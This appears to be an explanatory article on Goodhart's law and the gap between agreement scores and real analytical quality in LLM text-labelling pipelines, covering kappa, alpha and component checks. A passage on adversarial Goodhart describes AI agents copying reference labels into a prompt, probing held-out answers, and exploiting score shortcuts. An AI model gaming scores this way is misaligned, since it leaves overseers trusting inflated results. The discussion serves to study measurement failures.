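# Gaps between proxy scores and analytical quality in language-model pipelines

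## Proxy scores, analytical quality and Goodhart's law

A language-model pipeline is a fixed sequence of prompts, model calls, tools and code that turns inputs such as documents into an analysis. People build pipelines to label texts for social research, review contracts, grade written work and run experiments. Their builders must choose between versions, which may differ by a reworded prompt, a newer model or an extra checking step. Few teams can examine the whole analysis for every version, so most compare versions on a number that is easy to compute, such as the rate at which the output matches labels assigned by people, or a score from an LLM judge, which is another language model that evaluates the output.

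A proxy score is a number that stands in for analytical quality, which a pipeline's builders want but cannot easily measure. Because they keep whatever raises the score, the score may improve while the analysis stays the same or gets worse. Economists and social scientists met the same problem in the 1970s with money supplies, school tests and crime figures, and it is now usually called Goodhart's law.

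### A running example

Suppose a research team has 10,000 transcripts of interviews with people who recently left a job, and wants to know how many left because of their health. The team writes a codebook, a set of rules for labelling the transcripts. A transcript gets the label "health" if the speaker gives their own physical or mental health as a reason for leaving. Two trained coders apply the codebook to a random 600 transcripts and settle their disagreements by discussion to produce the reference labels. The team uses 300 of these transcripts as a tuning set to compare versions of the pipeline. It keeps the other 300 as a held-out set, which it doesn't use to change or choose the pipeline. The version that scores best on the tuning set then labels all 10,000 transcripts.

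The proxy score in this example is the percentage of transcripts on which the pipeline's label matches the coders' label. The optimiser is the person or program that changes the pipeline to raise that percentage, such as a team member rewriting the prompt, a search program that tries hundreds of wordings, or an AI agent that edits the code and reruns it.

Analytical quality requires that the labels be correct, that they rest on the right grounds, and that the team's conclusions from them be true. A pipeline can meet one of these requirements without the others, so a match alone does not establish quality. For example, a pipeline might correctly label a nurse's reason for leaving as "health" when the nurse left because of back pain, but cite the word "hospital" as its evidence. Because those grounds are wrong, it will probably give the same label to a hospital porter who left for better pay.

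A pipeline can get most labels right and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 speakers left because of their health. A pipeline that misses 500 of them and wrongly adds 500 others labels 90% of speakers correctly and yields the true total of 3,000. A pipeline that misses nobody but wrongly adds 1,000 is also 90% accurate, but a team relying on it will report that 40% left for health reasons, when the true figure is 30%.

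### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell wrote

Goodhart's law grew out of a failed forecast at the Bank of England, where Charles Goodhart was an economist. His memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) recounts that the Bank published research in 1970 showing that the public's demand for money followed a fairly stable statistical relationship. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone would control the money supply if the relationship held. The controls ended in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, but stayed stable for a narrower measure. Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest. Other developed countries had similar trouble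 in 1972–74, and almost everywhere the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart turned this observation into a law for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975, stating that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The law, which the memoir describes as a "jocular footnote", was a generalisation from a few countries over a few years, with no derivation. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities are genuine rather than flukes, but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

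Most people quote Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper about the auditing of British universities, and condenses a remark that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Strathern's version is broader than Goodhart's, since it covers any measure and any target, and blunter, since it omits his "tend to".

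The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law independently and, according to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), before Goodhart. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Unlike the other two statements, this one also covers damage to the thing being measured. One of Campbell's cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to test items, so the scores no longer showed what pupils had learned, and some teaching time had gone on memorising answers.

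### Four ways for a proxy to fail

These statements do not explain how a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, following an earlier list by Garrabrant. All four can occur in the transcript project.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises when the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error. Choosing the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. If a team tries forty prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the coders, that prompt is probably better than most, but some of its lead will come from mistakes that happened to match the coders' own. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this affects every inexact measure. It is the mildest of the four kinds. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of a prompt's true advantage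 is its observed advantage multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). If the error variance is one quarter of the goal variance, a prompt that scores 10 points above average is expected to be 8 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount the score.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which its relation to the goal has been observed. When the pipeline agrees with the coders on 65% of transcripts, most of the disagreements are the pipeline's errors, and fixing them raises both agreement and quality. At 95%, many of the remaining disagreements may be on transcripts where the coders slipped or the codebook is ambiguous, and a new version of the pipeline would gain agreement on those mainly by reproducing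 the slips. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Discounting for noise does not help, because the problem is extrapolation, and the failure is hard to predict from data in the ordinary range.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the reason the proxy and the goal were correlated. To save time, the team starts showing the coders the pipeline's label before they enter their own. Agreement used to rise when the pipeline got better at interpreting transcripts, but now it rises because tired coders accept the suggested label, even though the pipeline hasn't changed.

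The boundary of causal Goodhart is a little unsettled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers optimise a language model against a learned score, gives answer length as an example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition, this is a regressional or extremal effect because it involves selection without an intervention. The 2022 paper partly supports that classification with its prediction that the causal variant should look much like the regressional one in its experiments.

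*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. The team asks an AI agent to raise agreement on the tuning set. The agent finds the file of reference labels and copies them into the prompt as a lookup table. Agreement rises to 100%, but the pipeline is no better on the other 9,700 transcripts. The agent doesn't need to be malicious to do this, because the team made the score its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases as "cobra effects", after a story, perhaps a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

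In 2022 the *Scaling Laws* paper could set this variant aside because its models were too weak to deliberately game a score. That reason no longer holds. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes agents that tried both possible labels for a held-out case and compared the two scores to work out the true answer.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to Garrabrant's list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The history supports the second objection. By Goodhart's own account, his relationship failed because banks changed their behaviour, and noise had little to do with it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, treats the four names as candidate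 explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism. If agreement rises and experts find no improvement, any of the four could be responsible, and settling which one would take further evidence, such as a log showing that the agent opened the label file.

### Splitting a gain into its parts

For someone deciding whether to trust a pipeline, the mechanism often matters less than the amount. How much of a gain is real? When every quantity is on the same scale, a gain splits as follows:

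gain on the tuning set = overfitting gap + proxy gap + gain in quality

The overfitting gap is the part that vanishes when the team computes the same proxy score on fresh cases. The proxy gap is the part that survives on fresh cases but does not correspond to better analysis. To get all three terms, the team runs the first and the tuned version of the pipeline on both sets, and then asks subject experts to review the results on the held-out set. The experts reread the transcripts without seeing the coders' labels or knowing which version produced which output. They pass a label if it is correct and the passage cited for it supports it. Suppose the figures come out like this:

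| Measurement | First version | Tuned version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with coders, tuning set | 74% | 84% | 10 |
| Agreement with coders, held-out set | 74% | 80% | 6 |
| Labels that pass expert review, held-out set | 71% | 74% | 3 |

Of the 10 points, 4 disappear on fresh cases (the overfitting gap) and another 3 disappear under expert review (the proxy gap). The remaining 3 points are improvement in the analysis. The equation 10 = (10 − 6) + (6 − 3) + 3 always balances, but its terms can be measured wrongly.

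Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if they share a scale, as all three rows do here because they are percentages of transcripts. If the proxy were an LLM judge's mark out of ten, an expert pass rate could not be subtracted from it. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend other comparisons for such cases, such as checking whether the two measures rank the versions differently. They also say the measure of the target must be independent of the proxy. Experts who could see the coders' labels might repeat the coders' errors, which would make the proxy gap look smaller than it is. Experts also make their own mistakes, so some of their disagreement with the coders reflects error in the expert measure. A score near 80% on only 300 transcripts has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a real team would report gaps of 3 or 4 points with wide margins. It would also have to allow for having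 picked the winner out of many versions.

A per-transcript pass rate also doesn't measure whether the conclusions are true, which is part of analytical quality and needs a separate check. The two pipelines that were each right on 90% of transcripts would tie in an expert review of correctness, even though one overstates the share of health-related departures by 10 points.

The two gaps call for different tests because they have different causes. Overfitting comes from the particular 300 transcripts in the tuning set, so the lucky part of the gain disappears when the same score is computed on different transcripts. A proxy gap comes from the score itself, which is also used on the held-out set. If the coders, working quickly, tended to mark "health" whenever a speaker mentioned a doctor, a version of the pipeline that did the same would match them just as well on fresh transcripts as on old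 ones. The fault would stay hidden however many more transcripts the same coders labelled in the same way, and only a better judgement of the same transcripts would reveal it. Akhbari reports this pattern among research agents, which found shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent answer in a mathematics task, that kept scoring well on the held-out data.

If the team had expert review of fresh cases without the middle row, it would learn that 7 of its 10 points were illusory, but not what to do about it. Overfitting calls for more labelled cases or fewer trials against the same ones, while a proxy gap calls for a better codebook, better labels or a different score.

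Akhbari makes a different distinction, using terms that are easy to confuse with those used here. Akhbari's "proxy-quality gap" is the absolute difference between score and true quality for a single run, and the "overfitting tax" is the loss from picking the top scorer from many runs, since the score is likely to overstate that run's quality. The overfitting tax can contribute to both of the gaps defined here, because selection favours versions that were lucky on the tuning cases as well as versions that exploit a lasting fault in the score. An absolute difference also hides direction, which matters because a proxy gap can be negative. If the tuned pipeline corrects some of the coders' errors, each correction lowers its measured agreement with them, and quality may then rise by more than the score.

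### How large the gap can get

Goodhart's law does not specify the size of the gap, and an imperfect proxy can still be useful. In the worked example, the team that trusted the score did improve its pipeline, though by 3 points rather than 10. Ulurmak and Kurban argue more generally that stronger optimisation may widen the gap between proxy and target or may improve the target, and that researchers have to estimate which.

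In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show mathematically that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They use the same model as the regressional case, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and examine whether proxy and goal still correlate among the options with the highest scores. With normal errors, this correlation fades extremely slowly. With heavier tails it can drop to zero, which they call weak Goodhart, and further optimisation is then useless but harmless. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative, so the goal suffers as the score rises. This is strong Goodhart.

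By the paper's rough rule for normal errors, a proxy whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 remains informative until someone selects about the best one in 50 billion. With the same correlation but heavy-tailed errors, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. A correlation measured across ordinary versions of a pipeline is therefore a poor guide to how far a team can safely optimize the score.

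The model is much simpler than any real pipeline, and its assumption that error and goal are independent will often be false. Still, it suggests that in the transcript project, the copied label file is more worrying than small mismatches between coders and codebook. The mismatches behave like thin-tailed noise, so a team can tune against the agreement score for a long time and still improve the analysis somewhat. Copying the label file lifts agreement to 100% whatever the quality of the pipeline. If even one version in a thousand contains such an exploit, a search through several thousand versions will very probably put one at the top.

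## Deciding what agreement with labels can show

The transcript team tunes its pipeline for percent agreement with the coders. This measure is easy to compute and explain, but it is misleading when a category is rare. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. All three statistics compare only the final labels, so a pipeline that reaches the right labels for the wrong reasons scores as well as one that reasons correctly.

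### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of texts that get the same label from both sides:

p_o = matching labels / all texts

Suppose coders have read 1,000 transcripts and marked 50 speakers as having left because of an accident at work. A pipeline that always answers "no" would match the coders on the other 950 transcripts, or 95%, but would identify none of the 50 speakers.

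Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The chance agreement, p_e, is the sum over all categories of the share of texts that one side puts in a category times the share that the other side puts there. For the pipeline that always answers "no", p_e = (0.05 × 0) + (0.95 × 1) = 0.95, so kappa is 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

A better pipeline finds 30 of the 50 accidents and raises 20 false alarms. It matches the coders on 30 positives and 930 negatives, so its agreement is 96%, only one percentage point higher than that of the pipeline that found nothing. The pipeline and the coders each mark 5% of the texts as positive, so p_e = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58.

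Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of texts on which the two labels differ. D_e is the share of pairs that would differ if all the labels were pooled and paired at random. For a yes-or-no category with n labels, a of them positive, D_e = 2a(n − a) / (n(n − 1)). The better pipeline and the coders together produce 2,000 labels, 100 of them positive, so D_e is about 0.095 and alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.095, again about 0.58. With two coders and many texts, alpha and kappa are usually close. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

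Two further pipelines, one cautious and one eager, have the same kappa as the better pipeline but quite different faults:

| Pipeline | Accidents found (of 50) | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Share marked positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | −0.03 | 0% |
| Better | 30 | 20 | 96.0% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.0% |
| Cautious | 21 | 0 | 97.1% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2.1% |
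| Eager | 50 | 64 | 93.6% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 11.4% |

Percent agreement stays high even when a pipeline fails on a rare category, because most cases are easy negatives. Kappa and alpha reveal that failure but don't show whether the pipeline applies the label too often or too rarely. The coders found that 5% of speakers left because of an accident. A team that trusted the pipeline that under-applied this label would report 2.1%, and a team that trusted the one that over-applied it would report 11.4%. An alpha for several coders also doesn't show which of them disagrees with the rest.

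Many studies report the F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positives found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. It leaves out correct negatives, so a rare category can't inflate it, but it also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The last three pipelines in the table have F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.61.

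Kappa also depends on how common the category is. A pipeline that catches 90% of positives and correctly rejects 95% of negatives has a kappa of 0.85 when half the texts are positive, and 0.61 when 5% are. Comparing kappas from different collections of texts is therefore risky. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which had sparse labels to validate, reports F1, the Matthews correlation and Gwet's AC1. Reporting several measures is sensible because each misses different problems. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and the pipeline that finds nothing in the 1,000 transcripts would score about 0.95 on it, which makes AC1 a poor measure to tune against alone.

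Raw agreement and kappa also differ clearly in real data. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people and a language model each judged whether open-ended responses belonged to a category. On 100 random responses, raw agreement was between 93% and 96% for every pair. Kappa was 0.80 between the two people, 0.71 between the model and one person, and 0.66 between the model and the other. The 95% interval for the last figure ran from 0.39 to 0.86, so even a careful validation on 100 texts could not show whether the model was mediocre or very good.

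### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how consistently different coders or repeated runs give the same label. Construct validity is whether the labels capture the concept the researchers want to measure. If two coders both mark "health" whenever a speaker mentions a doctor, their kappa can reach 1 even though the labels record only whether a doctor was mentioned.

Poor reliability limits validity, since coders who label the same text differently can't all be right, but raising reliability doesn't by itself make the labels valid. Some disagreement may come from the concept itself. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three trained coders still overlapped by only 0.52 after three rounds of calibration, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of labels.

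The same word can name different concepts. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". One American project that counts crowds includes rallies in support of a person or a cause, while a widely used scheme for coding political events excludes them. A language model that labels by the general notion of protest it learned from its training text may agree fairly well with either project's coders while following neither definition.

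The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1995 that a valid measure needs evidence that respondents arrive at their answers in the way the theory of the concept describes. He called this the substantive aspect of construct validity, and it is the aspect that matters here. For example, a pupil can get an algebra problem right by trying each of the multiple-choice options in turn, without doing the algebra.

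### Pita's argument

In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) applies Messick's requirement to language models that label texts. Many social science concepts consist of relations between things in a text, such as who is suffering and what the writer thinks of it. Certain words tend to appear when those relations hold, but they also appear when the relations don't. A model can therefore reach a correct label either by working out the relations or by reacting to the words, and both raise an agreement statistic equally.

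Tuning for agreement can't distinguish a better reading of the concept from a closer correlate of it. Suppose the transcript pipeline has three versions. The first labels a transcript "health" when the speaker mentions a doctor, and agrees with the coders on 80% of transcripts. The second also looks for "clinic", "sick note" and "exhausted", and agrees on 88%. The third works out whether the speaker gives their own health as a reason for leaving, and also agrees on 88%. Replacing the first version with either of the others raises the score by the same amount, and held-out transcripts don't reveal the difference between them. The difference shows up only on other material, such as interviews with nurses, who mention doctors and clinics whatever their reason for leaving.

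Pita lists the usual ways to improve a pipeline, including further training on labelled texts, worked examples in the prompt, requests to reason step by step and a fuller codebook. Any of them might produce a pipeline that applies the concept, but Pita objects that a rise in agreement with the labels wouldn't show whether the pipeline was applying it. Pita calls a pipeline "theory-naive" when its labels don't depend on the relations that define the concept, however much theory its prompt contains.

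### How strong is the evidence?

Pita relies on published experiments, and they vary in how well they support the argument.

People put worked examples in prompts to show a model how to label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Examples with random labels were still much better than no examples. The examples helped by showing the models which labels were possible, what the texts were like and how to lay out the answer. For Pita, this suggests that the examples cue associations the model already has rather than teach it the codebook.

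However, the paper's "12 models" are six old language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, each run in two ways. Later work also complicates the result. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label, so that positive examples were labeled "negative" and vice versa. The accuracy of one large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. On two-way tasks, a score that far below 50% means the model had learned the reversed rule from the examples. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and models with extra training in following instructions followed the reversed labels less than those without it. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, repeated the random-label result on six small models and then gave all the examples the same wrong label, which reduced accuracy to 12% or less.

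So models do use the labels in examples, sometimes far too much. Random labels probably do little harm because they offer no consistent alternative to what the model has already learned. Min and colleagues' result supports the claim that a model can score well on a familiar task without learning it from the prompt, but not the broader claim that examples teach nothing. None of these experiments involved a codebook for a theoretical concept, and Pita accepts that they establish only a mechanism.

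A 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues, which Pita also cites, shows more directly how models can rely on a correlate. They trained models, including the early language model BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, one usually does follow from the other, so the researchers built test pairs for which that rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these pairs fell below 10%. Guessing would have given 50%, and expert annotators scored 97%.

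#### Speed dates

Models and people may also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 964 four-minute speed dates between students and asked how likely each pair was to exchange contact details. The researchers knew which pairs had done so. The model's ratings correlated with the outcome at only 0.12, and those of people who read the transcripts at 0.13. The model's ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings, at 0.21 to 0.35, depending on the question and on whether the people had read a transcript or watched a video.

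Pita attributes the agreement to both the model and the humans taking words such as "no" and "never" as signs of rejection, when these words were weakly associated with attraction. The correlations support this for the model but hardly for the humans. The use of negation correlated at −0.29 with the model's ratings, −0.06 with the human ratings and +0.09 with actual matches. Positive tone is a better example of a misleading cue shared by both, as it correlated at 0.28 with the model's ratings and 0.19 with the human ratings, but at only 0.05 with actual matches.

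Missing information is another reason the raters agreed with each other better than with the outcome. Whether two students swap numbers depends on looks, voice and manner, which a transcript leaves out. People who watched the videos reached a correlation of 0.31. Even perfect readers of the transcripts might agree closely and predict badly. The study therefore shows that shared cues can inflate agreement, but not how much of the agreement they explain. It used a 2023 version of GPT-4, with a check on Claude 3, and both models are now old. It also tested predictions that could be compared with an outcome, which someone who codes interviews for a moral concept usually doesn't have.

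#### Moral foundations

Pita's third body of evidence comes closest to the actual use. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority. As Pita summarises the studies, Rathje and colleagues asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, and it found about 15% of the comments that humans had marked as authority. Bulla and colleagues showed the same model all the foundations at once and asked which applied. GPT-4 then overused the authority label so heavily that only 13% to 19% of its authority labels were correct. Abdurahman and colleagues kept the texts fixed and changed the prompt. Authority came up 96% more often than in the human labels when the prompt had no worked examples, and 38% less often when it included them. Labels for care stayed stable across all three studies.

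The last comparison is the cleanest because the texts didn't change. It shows that prompt wording can reverse the direction of an error, which matters for estimating how common a concept is. Pita infers that a pipeline whose errors reverse in this way is not measuring authority at all. But the new prompt may have changed only how readily the model applies the label, not how it ranks the comments as candidates. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

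In these cases, low agreement was also enough to show that the labels were unreliable. The best model reached an F1 of 0.25 on authority, while the best human annotator reached 0.67. The GPT-4 results were unstable, though current models may be more stable. The moral-foundation studies don't include a model that agrees well for the wrong reasons, which is the case Pita's argument requires.

### Grain calibration

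Pita's remedy, called grain calibration, splits the concept into parts that a model can judge separately. The researcher turns each of the theory's conditions for the concept into a yes-or-no question, which Pita calls a clause. The model answers every clause and quotes the text that justifies its answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a label. "Grain" is how finely the researcher splits the concept. Clauses that are too coarse leave the difficult inference hidden inside them, but splitting too finely produces linguistic questions that are irrelevant to the theory.

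For the moral concept of care, Pita proposes three clauses:

1. Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability?
2. Is the welfare of a sentient being at stake, as opposed to mere negative feeling?
3. Does the writer take an evaluative stance toward the suffering?

The simplest rule is that a text expresses care only if all three answers are yes. Three invented comments show how it works:

| Comment | Suffering? | Welfare at stake? | Stance? | Label |
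|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They left the dog chained in the sun for two days. Unforgivable." | Yes: "chained in the sun" | Yes: "the dog" | Yes: "Unforgivable" | Care |
| "Two passengers suffered burns and a third broke an arm." | Yes: "suffered burns" | Yes: "Two passengers" | No | Not care |
| "That final was agony, and the referee was a disgrace." | Yes: "agony" | No | No | Not care |

All three comments contain words about harm, so a model that relied on those words alone would label all three as care and get two wrong. The clauses also let the researcher trace a mistake. If the pipeline labels the football comment as care, the researcher can look up whether it answered the second clause, the third, or both incorrectly.

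The full method can use a less strict rule. Pita suggests fitting a logistic regression, which weights each clause to best predict the human labels from the answers. The researcher compares these weights with the theory. If the suffering clause gets nearly all the weight and the stance clause almost none, the labels track the vocabulary of harm, and the researcher rewrites the clauses and fits the regression again. Two other warning signs are clauses whose answers always vary together although the theory separates them, and a large difference in agreement between the split version and a single prompt containing the whole codebook.

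The fitted weights still depend on the human labels, however. If the coders tended to mark care whenever they saw words of suffering, the regression would reproduce that habit. Pita argues that the theory, not the fit, decides which weights are acceptable. This works only to the extent that the theory is specific about the weights, and the method can't show that the theory is correct. Pita also excludes concepts that researchers develop from the data as they go, since these have no prior theory to split, and treats the method as unnecessary for simple positive or negative sentiment.

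### What a component check adds

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* contains no new data, so the example of care remains an outline. A month later, Pita (2026) published a test on authority in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, using 748 Reddit comments translated into European Portuguese. The rule for counting a comment as authority was fixed in advance and had no weights. A comment counted if it took a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values, or if it referred to an authority or the social order and also either took a stance on obedience or judged whoever held power.

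Each model labelled the comments twice, once with the whole codebook in a single prompt and once clause by clause. Pita calls the difference between the two F1 scores the recovery gap:

Δ = F1 (single prompt) − F1 (clauses and rule)

| Model | Single prompt | Clauses and rule | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA (9 billion parameters) | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
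| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

AMALIA is Portugal's publicly funded language model, and the figures in its row are for instructions in Portuguese. AMALIA's gap was 0.358 (95% interval 0.287 to 0.434) on the 448 comments Pita reserved for the main test. A team would have picked Llama based on agreement but GPT-OSS based on the recovery gap, so the component check provided information that the agreement score did not.

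Pita concludes that only about half of AMALIA's performance comes from the theory of authority and that the rest probably comes from shortcuts. Some of the errors fit this explanation. The single prompt labeled 46 comments as authority when every human coder had rejected that label, and a panel of language-model readers attributed 36 of those errors to surface signals, such as general moral outrage or the mere presence of a powerful person. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the panel's first two readings agreed on only 63% of cases and a third had to settle the rest.

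But a large gap could also arise because the model is bad at answering the clauses. AMALIA found an authority or a social order in only 17.9% of the comments, although half of the comments carried a positive label. Failure at that first step would ruin the clause-by-clause score however well the single prompt worked. Pita partly accepts this, describing the clauses as more than a model of that size can execute. In that case, the gap is useful for showing that a team can't vouch for AMALIA's grounds, but it doesn't measure how many of the labels rest on shortcuts.

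The F1 scores also make the single prompt look better than it is. Because half the comments were positive, a model that answered "yes" to all of them would score 0.67. AMALIA's 0.711 is not far above that, and kappa would have been a better measure of how well it separated the two groups. So this isn't a clear case of high agreement for the wrong reasons either.

A small gap is only limited evidence, as Pita also acknowledges. It shows that the model can perform comparably using the clauses, but the model may still reach its labels in another way when given the single prompt. Two versions can also have the same F1 while labeling different comments correctly. Pita had revised the clauses over seven rounds against English labels from the same source corpus, so GPT-OSS's good result is not fully independent of the tuning.

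Whether the quotations reveal how the model decided depends on which version the team uses. If the team uses the clauses and the rule to produce its labels, it can inspect the last step, because a known formula turns the answers into a label. It still can't see how the model arrived at each answer. The model may have decided that a sentient being's welfare was at stake because it saw the word "dog", and then quoted the word. If the team uses a single prompt and asks for supporting quotations, it can't see even the last step, because the model may choose a label first and look for a quotation afterwards. Halterman and Keith likewise warn that a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

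Quotations are still useful because a person can quickly check whether the words are in the text and whether they support the answer. In over half of the comments that Pita's panel examined for errors, AMALIA's quotations were at most partly grounded, misquoted or missing from the text. Sound quotations are weaker evidence than bad ones, because they show that the text supports the answer but not that the model used that support to reach it.

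Changing the input gives more direct evidence of what a label depends on. Halterman and Keith took a codebook on political violence in Pakistan and swapped the names of its categories, so that the definition of a riot could appear under another category's name. A model that follows the definitions should change its labels to match. They also added a rule that a category doesn't apply to any document that mentions an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into some documents. The two models tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did poorly on the elephant test and got worse when the category names were swapped or replaced with neutral ones. Both were small open models released in 2023 and 2024, so the result shows what the tests can detect but is only weak evidence about current systems.

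These tests show that Pita's argument is overstated. It holds for ordinary samples, but agreement with labels can separate a concept from its correlate in cases where the two call for different labels. Researchers chose such cases for the swapped-name test and for the test in which BERT's performance fell below 10%, and they scored both by agreement with known answers. However, someone has to suspect the correlate before choosing the cases. A component check needs less foresight because it starts from the theory, but it takes more work for each concept.

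The published trial covers one concept in one collection of comments, and none of its models is among the strongest of 2026. No experiment has yet shown that pipelines with a small recovery gap perform better on new kinds of text, or lead to truer conclusions, than pipelines chosen by agreement alone. That would be the most useful test, because it would show whether the additional work is worthwhile. Teams could also start optimizing for a small recovery gap, which they can achieve by making the single prompt worse or by writing clauses so broad that each restates the original question.

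## Checking the labels before optimising against them

A team should check its reference labels before it starts tuning, because agreement statistics and component checks both depend on them and the people who assign them make mistakes. Random mistakes lower the highest score a pipeline can reach by answering correctly. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a pipeline can raise its score by reproducing them. In one contract-review project, some labels were reversed, and an optimiser deleted correct rules to match them.

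### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the coders in the transcript project are right on 90% of transcripts and their slips fall at random. The label is either yes or no, so the pipeline matches the coders when both are right or both are wrong. If the pipeline is right on a share *a* of transcripts and the coders on a share *h*, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

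A perfect pipeline would agree with only 90% of the labels. A pipeline that is right on 95% of transcripts would score 86%, and one that is right on 85% would score 78%. The better pipeline still scores higher on average, but the ten-point difference in accuracy shrinks to eight points in agreement, so the team needs more transcripts to detect it.

Now suppose the coders' errors all have the same cause. In 30 of the 300 tuning transcripts, the speaker mentions a doctor but left for some other reason, and the coders mark all 30 as "health". They label the other 270 correctly. A careful pipeline and an imitating pipeline each make 15 errors on those 270. The careful pipeline labels the remaining 30 correctly, while the imitating pipeline reproduces the coders' mistake on all of them.

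| | Correct labels (of 300) | Matches with the coders (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | 270 (90%) | |
| Careful pipeline | 285 (95%) | 255 (85%) |
| Imitating pipeline | 255 (85%) | 285 (95%) |

The careful pipeline is right more often than the coders but scores ten points lower than the pipeline that imitates them. An optimiser would select the imitating pipeline, and testing on the held-out set wouldn't reveal the gap between score and quality.

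Real label errors are often at least partly systematic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that much of the machine-learning literature treats them as uniform noise, although some items are harder than others, some annotators are less reliable, and the same annotator can vary with circumstances.

### Estimating the ceiling

Rechecking a sample of the labels lets a team estimate how high a model can legitimately score. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when people on Tamil telephone calls have finished speaking, did this with 197 clips. Its labels were 99.3% accurate where two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% where they didn't, for a weighted average of 97.1%. A model that scored much higher than that would be matching labelling errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so label quality wasn't limiting its score. Three of the 197 verdicts from the recheck turned out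 to be wrong on a second listen.

Agreement between two people is another common benchmark. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.724 between its human experts and uses that figure, rather than 1, as the ceiling for an LLM judge. The judge reached 67% of that ceiling, and a newer model reached 82%.

Using the agreement between two human coders as the ceiling is fairer than requiring a kappa of 1, but it can set the ceiling too low. Two coders who are each right on 90% of transcripts and make errors independently will agree with each other on only 82%, whereas a perfect pipeline would agree with either of them on 90%. A pipeline that matches one coder on 86% of transcripts may be better than the coders or may share their errors, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

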